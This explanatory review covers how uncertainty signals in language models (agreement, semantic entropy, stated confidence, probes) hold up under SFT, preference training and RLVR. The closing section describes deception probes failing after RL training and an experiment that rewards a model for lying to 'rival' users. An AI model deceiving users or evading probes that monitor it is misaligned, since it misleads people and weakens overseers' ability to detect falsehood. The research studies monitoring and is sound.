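# Do inference-time uncertainty signals survive once models are trained against them?

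## What are these signals, and what would it mean for one to survive training?

A large language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Its text tends to be fluent whether or not it is true. An uncertainty signal is a quantity that a developer or user measures when the model answers, to estimate how likely the answer is to be wrong. A system can use this estimate to decide whether to decline a question, call for an outside check or hand the question to a stronger model. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes these uses and compares 24 ways of computing a signal from a model's visible output alone.

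Developers also use these quantities in training. They can reward a model when its answers agree with one another, penalise it for low confidence, or train it to report confidence that matches its accuracy. This training changes the quantities meant to reveal errors, so they may no longer do so.

### The signals, read off one question

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "In a Shakespeare play, Launcelot Gobbo is whose servant?" as an illustration. The expected answer is Shylock. Suppose a developer asks a model this question ten times, with some randomness in the sampling. In this made-up example, the model answers "Shylock" five times, "Shylock in The Merchant of Venice" twice, "Antonio" twice and "Jessica" once.

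Sample agreement is the share of repeated answers to one prompt that match. Seven of the ten answers name Shylock, so agreement is 0.7. The opposite measure is called sample disagreement or sample variance. The 0.7 figure is based on the largest group of matching answers, whereas counting agreeing pairs gives 22 out of 45, or 0.49. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) averages over pairs, while *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) counts how many of three further samples match the model's first answer. Agreement figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare directly.

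Semantic entropy deals with the fact that two of the strings above mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in one group if each entails the other in the context of the question, and they leave that judgement to another language model. The semantic entropy is then

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of samples in group k. With shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 it comes to 0.80. Treating every distinct string as its own group would give 1.22. Ten answers with one meaning score 0, and ten with ten different meanings score ln 10, about 2.30. This is the count-based version. The full version weights each group by the probabilities that the model assigned to its token sequences, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well.

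The grouping can go wrong. In one of their examples, the model gave a full date in some samples and only the year in others, and the procedure counted these as different meanings, which made a correct answer look uncertain. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it needs ten samples per question plus the comparisons between them. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) matched its detection quality with 59% of the samples by estimating the entropy more efficiently.

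Cross-prompt disagreement is how often the answer changes when someone rewords or reframes the question. Say the developer also asks "Whom does Launcelot Gobbo serve in Shakespeare?" and again mostly gets Shylock, but "Name the master of Shakespeare's Launcelot Gobbo" mostly yields Antonio, so one wording in three changes the answer. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for watching this signal because confidence in a fact should depend on the question's meaning. Confidence that changes with the wording is tracking something other than the fact. Answers often change this way. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the same model gave more than one answer across paraphrases for between 15% and 30% of benchmark questions.

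*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) sorts confident errors by whether any of 30 paraphrases, several instruction variants and five sampling settings produced the right answer. The classifications stabilized after about ten paraphrases. The paper calls an error that some variant corrects a "semantic illusion" and one that no variant corrects a "confabulation". (Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for nearly the reverse, an error that changes with the random seed.) An error that no wording corrects may still vary, for example if the model answers "Antonio" to one phrasing and "Jessica" to another, and comparing the answers then reveals it. If the model answers "Antonio" every time, the comparison doesn't reveal the error, because the answer is as consistent as a right one.

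Token entropy needs only one answer. It measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are, averaged over the answer. If a four-token answer has an entropy of 0.80 at the first token, where the model chooses between Shylock and Antonio, and 0.04 at each of the other three, the average is 0.23. A longer sentence around the same name would dilute this uncertainty further. The spread may also reflect wording rather than the fact in question, as when the model is split between opening with "Shylock" and opening with "He serves". *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) objects that token-level measures in general mix doubt about meaning with doubt about phrasing.

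Stated confidence is the probability of being right that the model writes down with its answer, as in "Shylock, 85%". It takes little computation and is available even when a company sells access only to a model's text. Wang and Zhang caution that the number may reflect a learned style of communication more than what the model knows. It also changes with the wording of the request. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked two recent models for their confidence again in equivalent words, and the stated confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of the answers. A related signal, P(True), is the probability that a model replies "True" when a second prompt asks whether a given answer is true.

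A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output, to estimate a property such as whether a claim is false. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. For the Gobbo answer, it might give a 0.15 probability of falsehood. Because the weights are learned from labelled examples, a probe can do worse on questions that differ from those examples. Farquhar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the model's final hidden state, and it performed worse when the training and test questions came from different datasets.

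Ensemble disagreement is the spread among several models' scores for the same thing. In training, these are usually reward models, which are trained to predict how highly a person would rate an answer. If five of them score the answer "Shylock" at 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 2.2 and 1.8, the standard deviation is 0.14. If they score "Antonio" at 2.5, 0.4, 1.9, −0.3 and 1.5, it is about 1.0, which suggests that at least some of these scores are unreliable. The spread measures uncertainty in the reward models' scores, and it can be high even if the model that wrote the answer had no uncertainty.

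### Ranking errors and getting the percentages right

Two properties make a signal useful, and it can have either without the other.

Discrimination is a signal's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A signal that does no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.0.

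A signal is calibrated if its confidence matches how often the answers are right, so that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, and the best possible score is zero.

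Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. One signal is 0.7 for every answer. Its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the same constant 0.7 to show that calibration is a property of a population of answers and doesn't help with any single answer. A second signal is 0.99 for the seven right answers and 0.95 for the three wrong ones. Its AUROC is a perfect 1.0, but its ECE is about 0.28 because its average confidence is 0.978 and the model's accuracy is only 0.7.

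The second signal is more valuable because a few labelled answers are enough to map 0.99 to "right" and 0.95 to "wrong", making it perfect in both respects. No remapping can make a constant signal rank answers.

A single score can hide this. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. The constant signal scores 0.21 and the discriminating one 0.27. Lamb and colleagues give the decomposition that explains the result:

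Brier = calibration error + outcome variance − resolution

Resolution is how much the true chance of being right differs between the cases the signal tells apart. For the constant signal, the terms are 0 + 0.21 − 0. For the other signal, they are 0.27 + 0.21 − 0.21, so its miscalibration (0.27) outweighs its perfect resolution (0.21).

The Brier score is nonetheless popular in training because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected score is best when the reported probability equals the true probability. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.9 and 0.30 for reporting 1.0.

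Real signals can also be better at ranking answers than at calibration, or the reverse. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages, and compared signals read from it. The average probability of the answer's tokens ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72, but was far too high, with an ECE of 0.36. The paper attributes this overconfidence to the model committing to an answer in its reasoning before writing it out. A linear probe on the same model was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.10, but its AUROC was only 0.55, barely above chance.

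Farquhar and colleagues measured how well these signals rank answers when models haven't been trained against them. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over ungrouped answer strings and 0.687 for their probe. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, found that published figures for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a system using a signal with an AUROC of 0.71 has to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful ones. At 0.85, it still has to withhold about 28% of its right answers.

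Meyer and colleagues have since reported AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for the stated confidence of two recent models on trivia questions. These results are encouraging but imprecise, because the models made only nine and eight errors on 99 questions.

In the same small study, agreement missed four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight, because all three additional samples supported the wrong answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a more severe case, using only answers to which instruction-tuned models gave a probability of at least 0.95. Sample agreement had an AUROC of 0.535 in one model and 0.516 in another, barely better than chance, while the entropy of the output distribution had AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732. Using only the most confident answers makes the task harder for any signal, but the two signals evidently differ in which errors they detect.

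An AUROC can also fall below 0.5. Cherif found that semantic entropy was slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones on four small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Cherif suggests that the wrong answers converged on common misconceptions while the right ones were phrased in varied ways. Flipping the score makes it somewhat useful, but one needs to know the right answers to tell that it should be flipped.

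### Five ways a signal can meet training

Most of the training at issue is reinforcement learning. The model, in this setting the policy, is a distribution over answers. It samples an answer, a reward function turns the answer into a number, and an update makes high-reward answers more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) the reward is 1 if the answer checks out against a known solution and 0 if it does not. Many set-ups subtract a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from its starting distribution, so that training maximises

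E[reward] − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

with β setting the price. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio between the new and the old probability of the answers that the policy now gives. If the starting model answers Shylock, Antonio and Jessica with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a policy that always answers Shylock has a divergence of ln(1/0.7), or 0.36. One that always answers Antonio has ln(1/0.2), or 1.61. The penalty therefore does least to prevent sharpening, which is training that concentrates probability on the answers the model already preferred.

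Developers can train a signal to be accurate by scoring it against known answers. Damani and colleagues do this with a model's stated confidence. Their reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and that 1 or 0. A model that states 90% confidence and is wrong loses 0.81. Inflating its confidence on every answer doesn't help the model, because that increases the penalty when it is wrong.

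This doesn't hold when a reward or penalty pushes the signal in one direction. A developer without known answers might reward the policy for agreeing with the majority of its own samples. On the Gobbo question, that reward favours Shylock, which happens to be correct, but it would have favoured Antonio just as strongly if Antonio had been the majority answer. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses a mixed reward that combines each answer's correctness with its consistency with the other samples, so known answers constrain the push towards agreement.

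A signal may instead be used to filter the training data, without entering the reward. For example, a developer might train only on questions where at least seven of ten samples agree. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) shows how this can fail, in an experiment that trained a 4-billion-parameter model to state a confidence equal to its own ten-sample agreement. A filter based on the most common answer left nearly all the training targets at high confidence, so the model had few examples of doubt to learn from. Without the filter, the stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.774 but was still poorly calibrated, as answers the model marked 95% were right 77.1% of the time.

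Signals also change as a side effect of training for something else. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the entropy of the first generated token fell steadily during reinforcement learning and that sampled answers grew more alike. This can happen even when the reward has no entropy term. Probes are subject to representation drift, in which training changes the model's activations and therefore a probe's output on the same text. Side effects can also make a signal look better than it is. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a model's accuracy, which by itself narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but the ranking of answers was only about as good as before and the calibration problem remained.

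Finally, developers can hold a signal out of training and use it only to check the result. Training then puts no direct pressure on the signal, but it can still change the signal by changing the model's outputs and activations.

### What counts as survival

A signal survives training if it still separates the trained model's right answers from its wrong ones. In practice, that means an AUROC clearly above 0.5 on new answers whose correctness is known. Comparing this with the AUROC before training shows how much the signal has weakened.

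The signal has to be tested on the trained model's own answers because training changes which mistakes a model makes. A probe may still score very well on old answers but fail on the errors the model now makes.

Under this definition, a signal survives if it still ranks right answers above wrong ones, even if the scores themselves change. Suppose right answers scored around 0.7 and wrong ones around 0.4 before training, and they score 0.95 and 0.85 afterward. The ranking is intact, so the signal has survived, but an alarm set to go off below 0.5 will no longer do so. A developer who watches only the alarm would conclude that the signal was lost, when the threshold just needs to be reset.

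In the harder case, the signal really does give every answer the same reading. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 30 are wrong, and a yes-or-no signal flags 24 of the wrong answers and 7 of the right ones. Its recall, the share of wrong answers that it flags, is 80%. After training, the signal flags nothing. At least two explanations are possible. Training may have fixed the 24 flagged errors, leaving the 6 that were never flagged. Or all 30 errors may remain, but the model now produces them in a way that the signal doesn't flag.

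| | Before training | After: flagged errors repaired | After: all errors remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 94 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 6 | 30 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Right answers flagged | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The signal's output, recall and AUROC are identical in the last two columns, and the signal does not meet the definition of survival in either. Yet one model is right 94% of the time and the other 70%, and telling them apart requires truth labels that do not depend on the signal. A small sample is enough, since a random check of 50 answers would find about 3 errors in the first case and about 15 in the second.

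A signal can thus lose its use because training succeeded, even if it continues to flag answers. If training repairs the 24 flagged errors and the signal still flags the same 7 right answers, its recall falls to zero and its AUROC drops to 0.46. The signal itself hasn't changed, but training has removed the errors it could detect. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target, describes the column in which all 30 errors remain. A fall in AUROC alone does not establish that the law applies.

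Correctness labels have to come from outside the model, because an evaluator who treats the majority of the model's samples as the truth will count every unanimous answer as right, even when it is wrong. Ordinary benchmark labels also contain enough mistakes to matter here. When Meyer and colleagues inspected one model's 14 apparent errors by hand, they found that four were right answers the automatic scorer had marked wrong, and that a fifth question had a disputed answer. In the repaired case above, where six true errors remain, that many mislabelled answers would nearly equal the number of true errors.

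## Why do the signals work at first, and what does ordinary post-training do to them?

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference training often follows, raising the probability of answers that raters preferred relative to those they liked less. Many developers also add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). These stages change the uncertainty signals even when nobody rewards or penalises a signal, so researchers need to know how much a signal would have changed anyway before they can measure the effect of training against it.

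### Calibration as a by-product of prediction

Base models are not trained to express doubt, yet the level of agreement among their sampled answers often matches their accuracy. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sample many answers to a question and use a "collapsing function", typically another language model, to reduce each answer to its meaning. The model's semantic confidence is the share of samples with the most common meaning, which is 0.7 on the Gobbo question. A model is semantically calibrated if this share matches how often the most common meaning is right.

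Even a constant signal can be calibrated, but a calibrated signal that varies between questions can also rank answers to some extent. If a calibrated model has 90% confidence on half of the questions and 50% on the other half, most of its errors fall in the less confident half, and the AUROC is 0.74.

The explanation starts from the loss that pre-training minimises. This is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. Take the questions on which a model is 70% confident, and suppose that its most common answer is right on only 60% of them. One could adjust the model by multiplying the probability of every string with the top meaning by exp(τ) and rescaling so that the probabilities still sum to one. The average loss on these questions changes by

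ΔL(τ) = ln(0.7·exp(τ) + 0.3) − 0.6·τ

At τ = 0 the slope of this expression is the confidence minus the accuracy, 0.7 − 0.6. Because the slope is positive, a slightly negative τ lowers the loss. The best value is about −0.44, which lowers the confidence to exactly 60% and reduces the loss by about 0.023 per question. If 70% of the answers had been right, the slope would have been zero and no adjustment of this kind would have helped.

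Nakkiran and colleagues prove that perfect calibration is equivalent to what they call local loss optimality, which means that no adjustment that depends only on the confidence can lower the loss. This holds for any model, any way of grouping answers and any distribution of questions. They also show that a model is close to calibrated if and only if it is close to locally optimal.

The claim that real base models are locally optimal is unproven and rests on two conjectures, each supported by a proof of a weaker result. One is that pre-training finds any improvement the model could easily learn. An earlier theorem by Błasiok and colleagues supports this in a simplified setting, where small networks can represent a set of adjustments and training finds the lowest loss among somewhat larger networks.

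The other conjecture is that this adjustment is easy to learn. It applies to whole answers, but the model writes one token at a time. To make all answers that mean Shylock less probable, the model has to change its probabilities from the first token, including for openings such as "He serves" that could lead to either name. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the adjusted probabilities if it is given, at each token, the probability that the answer will end up with the top meaning. So the model must be able to predict which answer it is about to give, but it doesn't need to predict whether that answer is right.

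According to the theory, base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Models trained with preference methods or reinforcement learning may not be, because these methods replace the cross-entropy loss that the theorem relies on. The theory then gives no reason to expect calibration, though it doesn't rule it out. Chain-of-thought answers, in which the model writes out its reasoning first, may also be miscalibrated, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before carrying it out.

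### Tests on base and tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, and drew 50 samples per question. They asked the models to answer with a short phrase, a full sentence or, on the mathematics problems, a chain of thought.

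Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated. This held for both phrases and full sentences, even in models with a billion parameters or fewer. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, which fits the theory that a model has to predict its own answers, not the truth, to be well calibrated.

Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident. To see which stage of training was responsible, the team compared three models descended from Mistral-7B. The base model and the one with only SFT were better calibrated than the one also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of answers and increases the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Its loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap widens, whereas cross-entropy stops rewarding extra confidence beyond a certain point.

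Base models were calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately but became underconfident when they used chain-of-thought reasoning first. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, their most common final answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality of the samples. With reasoning, the tuned models were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct. Reasoning therefore breaks the match between agreement and accuracy, but it does not always cause overconfidence, which is the dangerous error.

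The team also tested the condition behind the theory by training a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the distribution of answers the model would give. Models tended to be well calibrated where the add-on predicted this distribution well. The chain-of-thought cases had both poor predictions and high calibration error. A developer could run this check without knowing any correct answers. The evidence for this check is a correlation across 15 combinations of model size and answer style, all from one model family and one dataset.

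The theory applies only to questions that resemble the pre-training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model that predicts human text well may repeat a popular mistake with a level of confidence that reflects how often people make it.

Training too long with cross-entropy can also worsen calibration, even while accuracy improves. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that continued fine-tuning raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 93.00% to 93.40% and its ECE from 2.82% to 6.33%. For Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy rose from 95.30% to 96.70% and ECE from 2.37% to 3.14%. Nakkiran and colleagues explain similar behaviour in image classifiers by noting that practitioners often keep training after the loss on new data has started to rise, because accuracy is still improving. The theorem guarantees calibration only for a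 model that minimises that loss.

### Answers that become uniform

A developer can often fix miscalibration by rescaling the confidence, but not if the sampled answers to each question all agree with one another. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how often this happens for a question by drawing ten answers to each one and counting the questions on which all ten fell into one group.

On 200 TruthfulQA questions, the rate was 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the tuned version. Liu then followed two families of models through their training stages. One goes from Mistral-7B to Zephyr through SFT and DPO. The other goes from Llama-3.1-8B to Tulu-3 through SFT, DPO on a more varied set of preferences, and RLVR.

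| Model | Training | Questions with one group | Average groups per ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | Tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B | Base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral-7B | SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Zephyr | SFT and DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Tulu-3 | SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Tulu-3 | SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Liu concludes that DPO drives the loss of diversity, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. With 200 questions, an increase from 1.5% to 4.0% means going from three questions to eight, and SFT reduced the average number of groups in the Mistral family by about as much as DPO did. Qwen3-14B has by far the largest effect, but its developers have not published an SFT-only version, so nobody can attribute that effect to a particular stage. The Tulu-3 result is more informative. Only one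 question in 200 collapsed to a single group, and the average number of groups rose slightly after SFT. Preference training can evidently preserve most of the diversity, although the Tulu-3 result doesn't show whether this is due to its preference data, the RLVR stage or something else.

The choice of grouping method matters even more. Liu's main method groups two answers if they share enough pairs of adjacent characters, so it measures wording as much as meaning. A base model that phrased one fact in ten ways could be counted as giving ten different answers. On all 790 TruthfulQA questions, the tuned Qwen3-14B had a rate of 40% by this method and 79% when Liu compared the answers with an embedding model, which turns text into vectors that reflect its meaning. Grouping by mutual entailment, the method that Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), gave only 6% to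 9% on the 200-question subset. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the rate was 1.0% by shared characters, while two embedding models gave 78% and 92% on a subset of 50 questions. The numbers of groups per question from the two embedding models were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.033.

The reported thresholds also have a problem. Raising the similarity threshold for merging two answers can only split groups, so the share of questions with a single group should fall. Instead, in the main sweep it rises from 28% to 55% as the character threshold goes from 0.3 to 0.5, which suggests a mistake in the sweep or its description. The share also depends on answer length. Liu capped most answers at 40 tokens, and raising the cap to 200 tokens on a set of 50 questions cut the share from 32% to 8%. The base model stayed near 0% at every length. The results therefore support the direction of the change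 better than its size.

On questions where all ten answers fall into a single group, Liu reports that semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. This is true by construction, because the entropy is zero whether the answers are right or wrong. The same would hold for the base model on its two single-group questions. Unanimity can still carry information when all questions are compared. For example, suppose 40 of 100 questions have unanimous answers, and 36 of those 40 are answered correctly, compared with only 24 of the other 60. A signal that records only whether the answers are unanimous then has an AUROC of 0.5 within the unanimous questions and 0.75 over all 100.

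On all 790 TruthfulQA questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.548 with character-based groups and 0.542 with embedding-based ones, while token entropy reached 0.599. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603 on the questions where the character-based method found a single group, so it contains a little information that the samples have lost. In half of the 24 question categories, it ranked wrong answers as more certain than right ones. Another language model labeled the answers, and its verdicts matched TruthfulQA's reference answers 77% of the time. On GSM8K, the same tuned model's token entropy had an AUROC of 0.724, but answer length alone reached 0.849.

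Liu's explanation is that preference training removes variation between answers but leaves much of the uncertainty within each answer. Measurements on the Mistral family do not support this well, because token entropy, which measures uncertainty within an answer, fell more than semantic entropy, which measures variation between answers. From the base model to Zephyr, average token entropy fell from 1.175 to 0.776 (34%) and semantic entropy fell from 2.170 to 1.897 (13%). It remains unclear why token entropy still ranks some errors in Qwen3-14B.

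*The Alignment Paradox* supports the main finding with short factual answers, for which grouping is less of a problem. It compares five pairs of base and tuned models on 22,267 questions. The tuned models gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. For 68.4% of these confident errors, ten more samples all gave the same false name or entity. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on tuned ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ECE of the answer probabilities rose from 0.018 to 0.262 after tuning.

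Part of this gap comes from the prompts. The base models saw worked examples, while the tuned models saw the question in their usual chat format and were 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate. With the base models' prompts, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. These ratios are rough because the paper's counts are inconsistent, with 1,768 confident errors for the tuned Qwen3-8B in the main comparison and 924 in the comparison of prompts. Changing the training objective gave better evidence that it matters. Limiting how far DPO could widen the gap between preferred and rejected answers, with a tighter limit where the model was uncertain, cut Mistral-7B's confident errors by up to 35.3% relative to standard DPO.

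A model whose samples agree can still be easy to sway. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested how the framing of a question affects the answer in four openly published training pipelines, including Tulu-3. In all four, post-training increased agreement with a stance stated in the question. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect of a stated stance rose from +19 to +42 at the DPO stage. Drawing ten samples of one wording would not reveal this dependence, because all ten would share the same framing.

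### What rewarding correct answers does to confidence

RLVR rewards accuracy directly, so one might expect it to be kinder to the signals than preference training. The reward has a different flaw. Return to the questions on which the model is 70% confident and its preferred answer is right 60% of the time, and suppose for simplicity that one alternative is right in the other 40%. If the model gives its preferred answer with probability q, its average reward is

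0.6·q + 0.4·(1 − q)

This is 0.52 at a confidence of 60%, 0.54 at 70% and 0.60 at 100%. Cross-entropy would lower this model's confidence to 60%, but the reward pushes it towards 100%.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, prove a general form of the conflict. If a model is overconfident, and its confidence is higher on correct responses, then the change that most increases accuracy works against the change that most improves calibration. They also argue that, without a term that rewards entropy, the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. That is too strong, since any mixture of correct responses earns the full reward. The reward allows a model to keep several correct lines of reasoning, but does nothing to preserve them. Complete confidence is well calibrated on training questions that the model always gets right, but it does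 harm when it carries over to questions that the model gets wrong.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLVR and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Ordinary ECE can fall just because accuracy improves, so they measured overconfidence error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model was already badly overconfident before training, and RLVR made it somewhat worse. Damani and colleagues use a model trained with the same kind of reward as the baseline for their calibration reward.

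In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions and content moderation, using the probability of the final choice as the confidence. Their results show how accuracy affects ECE. On CommonsenseQA, RLVR raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 80.51% to 83.78% and lowered its ECE from 16.78% to 14.80%. If the model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE, which comes to 97.3% before training and 98.6% after. ECE would then have fallen only because accuracy rose more than confidence did.

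SFT lowered the same model's ECE to 5.96%, with an accuracy of 81.33%, and calibration also improved on datasets outside the training set. This agrees with the theory, but the models differed in more than their training method, because the SFT models answered directly while the RLVR models reasoned before choosing. Yaldiz and colleagues found that the reasoning usually settles the answer, so the final token just repeats it with a probability near 1. They sampled 64 responses per question from the starting models and found no well-calibrated lines of reasoning for RLVR to reinforce. Some of the difference may therefore come from measuring confidence after the reasoning rather than from the training method.

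Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, offer the clearest evidence that it matters when confidence is measured. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one mixture of mathematics problems in three ways: by SFT on a stronger model's correct solutions, by RLVR, and by distillation, in which the stronger model guides the student token by token on the student's own attempts. They measured confidence from the model's next-token probabilities at three points. Before the model began to reason, they tested whether confidence predicted which problems it would solve by majority vote. While it reasoned, they tested whether low confidence could identify attempts worth stopping early, and this signal was strongest in the model trained by SFT. After it finished, they tested whether keeping only the most confident 10% of its attempts improved the majority vote.

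| Training | AUROC of confidence before reasoning | Accuracy, majority of all attempts | Accuracy, majority of the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RLVR | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

On all four test sets, the model trained with RLVR was less confident before reasoning on problems it went on to solve than on those it failed, so using this confidence to pick out hard problems would have worked worse than chance. Yet the RLVR model was the only one that gained clearly from filtering its finished attempts by confidence. Li and colleagues found that its confidence was uninformative early in its reasoning and became reliable once it had committed to an approach. More than half of the average gain from filtering came from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, so the size of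 the gain is uncertain.

This result is compatible with the rise in overconfidence that Ma and colleagues found. Filtering compares several attempts at the same problem, whereas most AUROCs in this literature compare answers to different problems. A model can be far too confident on hard problems overall and still be more confident in its correct attempts at a given problem than in its incorrect ones.

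The amount of SFT a model has had also affects how much spread RLVR removes. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter coding model lost 24% of its token entropy during RLVR if it had first made one pass through the SFT data, 28% after about four passes, and 64% after nearly six. These figures come from a single random seed. In the model given nearly six passes, the chance that at least one of ten attempts solved a problem fell from 70.0% to 55.3% during RLVR. A 6.7-billion-parameter model from another family showed no such fall, so reinforcement learning does not always narrow a model's range of solutions.

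### Probes that nobody trained against

Several studies have found that probes fail after training that never involved them, even though probes read internal activations rather than the model's words. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) tested deception probes on four models after RLVR. According to figures from that work quoted in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), the average AUROC outside the probes' original domain fell to 0.376, with a standard deviation of 0.261, so the damage varied widely. One dramatic interpretation of an AUROC below 0.5 is that the model has learned to hide the truth or no longer represents it.

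Jayabahu shows that the way a researcher fits a probe can produce the same result. In a simple game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. Each trial's prompt assigns a new pair of letters to the two values, so the model can't succeed by always preferring one letter. After training, a Gemma-2-9B model answered falsely on every rival trial that Jayabahu evaluated. The model answered falsely because of the reward, not ignorance, but the problem applies to any probe fitted on a narrow set of cases.

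Jayabahu fitted a truth probe to the trained model's activations using only the ally trials and then tested it on rival trials. At the final layer, the probe's AUROC was 0.006, averaged over three training runs, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so a linear classifier could still recover the true bit from them.

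This happens because the labels for the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same with an ally. A probe fitted on these trials may detect either one, and the fitting data can't distinguish them. Jayabahu calls this ambiguity "perfect aliasing". With a rival, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to exactly 1. A probe that has picked up the called-for answer will score near 0 for truth and near 1 for the called-for answer. Including rival examples in the fitting data rules out the possibility that the probe detects the called-for answer instead of the truth.

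The failure can occur without training. When Jayabahu instructed an untrained Gemma-2-9B to deceive rivals, the ally-only probe scored 0.015, and it scored 0.019 on an instructed Qwen2.5-14B. Reward training also doesn't always cause the failure, since the probe had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 on two models that learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. So a low score after reinforcement learning doesn't by itself show that the training changed how the model represents the truth.

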